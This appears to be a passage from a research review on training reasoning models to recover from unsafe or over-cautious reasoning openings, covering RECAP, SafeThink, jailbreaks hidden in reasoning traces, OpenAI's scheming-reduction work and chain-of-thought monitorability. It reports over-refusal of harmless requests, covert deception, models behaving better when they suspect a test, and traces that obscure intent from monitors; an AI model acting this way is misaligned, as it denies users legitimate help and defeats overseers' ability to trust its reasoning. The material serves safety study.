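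When the researchers asked DeepSeek models whether such text was useful, the models usually judged it correctly, except when it was reasoning that contained mistakes. But when their own reasoning began with the same text, they often continued from it and got the question wrong. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short, irrelevant openings. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the opening did not remove this pattern.

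Yang and colleagues then hid a harmful request and a jailbreak inside the reasoning trace for a harmless question. In three model families, the smallest model tested gave the fewest harmful answers. For DeepSeek's models, the trend reversed when the attack came through the user's message, so resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

### Practising recovery

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards good answers but seldom makes a model practise escaping from bad reasoning. Peng and colleagues designed a method called RECAP to provide that practice:

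1. For a harmful request, a weakly safeguarded model writes unsafe reasoning. For a harmless request, a model that the team has made over-cautious writes reasoning that leans towards refusal.
2. The first 500 words of this reasoning become the opening of the trace for half of the requests. The other half start normally.
3. The model in training continues the trace and answers, making 16 attempts at each request.
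4. Graders score only the final answer, for safety if the request is harmful and for helpfulness if it is harmless.
5. Training adjusts the model only on the text it wrote after the opening.

In a simplified form, each attempt changes the model's internal numbers in proportion to

A × ∇ log p(c, a | x, r₀),

where x is the request, r₀ the borrowed opening, c the model's continuation of the trace and a its answer. A is the attempt's reward minus the average for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The opening appears only to the right of the bar, so the model reads it as context and gets no training in writing it.

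For example, a request might ask for instructions on building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the borrowed opening starts to work out how to do it. If 12 of the 16 attempts continue the plan and score 0, while the other four stop and refuse, scoring 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is then about 1.7 for each refusal and −0.6 for each failure. Training makes a continuation such as "But wait, why would someone want to do this?" more likely and the instructions less likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt does well, the method discards the request because there is little to learn from comparing them.

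If training included the opening, each successful refusal would also make the harmful reasoning before it more likely. Failed attempts would make that reasoning less likely and might largely cancel this out, but excluding the opening avoids the problem.

The over-cautious openings instead describe harmless questions as unsafe. One example is a user asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The model earns reward only if it overrides the opening and explains how to stop the program.

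### What RECAP improved

Peng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. They compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without borrowed openings. In the table, the first four tests measure safety and the last two measure helpfulness, all scored out of 100.

| Test | Llama 8B: before | Llama 8B: ordinary | Llama 8B: RECAP | Qwen 14B: before | Qwen 14B: ordinary | Qwen 14B: RECAP |
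|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Harmful requests, unsafe opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress jailbreaks | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest, harmless | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Fortress, harmless | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

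RECAP's average gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Nearly all of the 12.3% comes from the test with unsafe openings, which closely resembles the training. The jailbreak result is more impressive because those tests used no borrowed openings. Most of the gain in helpfulness came from the Llama model, which ordinary training had made over-cautious. RECAP did not reduce maths scores.

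The openings helped only when their reasoning was flawed. In an experiment with the Llama model, safe openings gave worse results than none, probably because the model could earn its reward just by continuing them. Using unsafe openings for every harmful request also worked less well than using them for only some. Peng and colleagues think the model failed to learn to begin safe reasoning by itself when it was always given an opening.

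### A reminder in the first few steps

A developer can also correct a reasoning trace while the model is in use, without further training. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on six models that reason about images as well as text (*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, 2026). In their system, SafeThink, a separate model scores the safety of each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step and inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" before the reasoning model tries again.

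On one set of jailbreaks, this cut the success rate against R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65%. Accuracy on a visual maths test fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%. Correcting only the first one to three steps was usually enough. This fits the evidence that a model's activity at the first token of its trace often predicts whether it will refuse.

Phrases that mentioned safety redirected harmful reasoning, but "Wait, think again" did not. Sampling 20 possible next steps and choosing the safest also failed without a safety reminder. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the models could still behave safely but were very unlikely to do so during an attack. They chose their phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks they tested it on, so it may work less well against new kinds of attack.

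### Does RECAP support the case for exposure?

RECAP gives good evidence that exposing a model to harmful text during training can make it safer. The unsafe openings improved resistance to jailbreaks the model had not encountered, and safe openings did not have the same benefit. Training teaches the model to move away from an unsafe opening, as it does with the rejected answer in a preference pair.

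The original argument for exposure is instead that a model needs harmful text in pretraining to recognise harm. Peng and colleagues started from models that had already finished pretraining, so their results can't show whether filtering would have left those models less able to learn. Yang and colleagues' work also suggests that models often can't recover from a bad thought even when they can recognise it. Researchers could test the original claim by applying RECAP to two models that differ only in whether developers filtered their pretraining data.

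It is also unclear whether the openings have to be harmful. The over-cautious openings contain nothing dangerous, yet the models learned to override those too. Perhaps any wrong start would teach a model to reconsider. Starting the reasoning about harmful requests with irrelevant text, such as the passage on photosynthesis, would help to test this.

RECAP can also train a model to write harmful reasoning. It excludes the borrowed opening from training, but when an attempt succeeds, it reinforces everything the model wrote after that opening. If the model continues a criminal plan for 200 words and then refuses, those 200 words become more likely. The model earns no more reward for turning back immediately than for turning back late. When Peng and colleagues gave trained models unsafe openings, 69% of the first signs of reconsideration came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning,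 and 12% came in the last quarter.

RECAP has a further drawback for dangerous technical knowledge, because someone has to produce the hazardous reasoning and show it to the model. In the experiments on medical text, a model became more familiar with words it read as context, even when it wasn't trained to predict them. RECAP therefore seems better suited to content about scams and deceit than to weapons protocols.

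### Safe reasoning or a display of it

A model might learn to write what a careful model would write while something else determines its choices. OpenAI faced this possibility when it used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The team taught two reasoning models a short set of principles, including a ban on strategic deception and a duty to report violations.

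The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. After training, the rate across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. On conversations that resembled ordinary use, a separate measure of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the smaller drop in deception is a reason not to assume that the reduction in covert actions would hold outside the tests.

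The models also became more likely to realise that they were in a test. Covert actions increased when researchers removed this realisation from the trace and decreased when they added it. The reasoning therefore influenced behaviour, but some of the good behaviour depended on the model believing it was being tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning for new skills also increased this awareness, so training on safety principles was not its only cause.

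RECAP puts less direct pressure on the trace because its graders see only the answer. But rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning before it, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* warns that this can still make traces look safe. RECAP relies on the same reinforcement to teach a model to abandon flawed reasoning.

In another test, Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace with unsafe reasoning and made the model answer immediately. Models trained with RECAP still gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. An attacker who controls the trace therefore gains little. But a model that can ignore a harmful trace may also depend less on its trace in general, which would make it harder to predict what the model will do by monitoring the trace.

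### Encouraging good reasoning and penalising bad reasoning

The probabilities of all possible reasoning traces add up to 1, so training that makes good reasoning more likely must make other reasoning less likely, including open admissions of bad intentions. A penalty that applies only to the trace also makes such admissions less likely, but it leaves the reward for a bad action in place. Training on good examples encourages both safe reasoning and safe answers, because each example pairs the two.

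Suppose a model writes an openly bad plan in 20% of its traces. It acts badly after 90% of those traces and 1% of the others, or 18.8% of the time overall. If training reduces open plans to 2% and the other two rates stay the same, bad actions fall to about 2.8%. If training reduces open plans to 2% only by changing the wording, bad actions stay at 18.8%, and about 17% of the traces without an open plan now lead to a bad action. Open plans fall equally in both cases, so a developer has to check the actions as well.

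*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* offers a way to predict which outcome is more likely by classifying rewards as aligned, unrelated or in conflict. In one task, a model had to track coin flips while being penalized for long reasoning traces. These demands conflicted, and the model began using abbreviations that people could no longer interpret with confidence. By the same logic, teaching a model to reason about safety should carry less risk when safe answers also earn the most reward. If a badly designed task rewards cheating, the model may earn the most reward by stating its principles and cheating anyway.

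Developers can also train a trace to be informative instead of making it look safe. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this by increasing the mutual information between the trace r and the answer a, which for a given request x is the average of

log [p(a | x, r) / p(a | x)].

The measure is zero if the trace reveals nothing about the answer beyond what the request already reveals. In three models whose traces had become poor guides to their behaviour, the training restored most or all of the performance that monitors had lost. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models without this problem. In principle, a trace written in a private code could also score well, but Anwar and colleagues found that the gains came with more faithful reasoning.

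Training can shorten reasoning traces without ruining them for monitoring. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested whether traces predicted a model's answers to related questions and whether they revealed when a deliberate change to the input had influenced an answer. Shorter traces usually did worse on the first test but mostly remained useful on the second. Researchers could run the same tests before and after training with ThinkSafe or RECAP to find out whether making answers safer also makes traces less informative.
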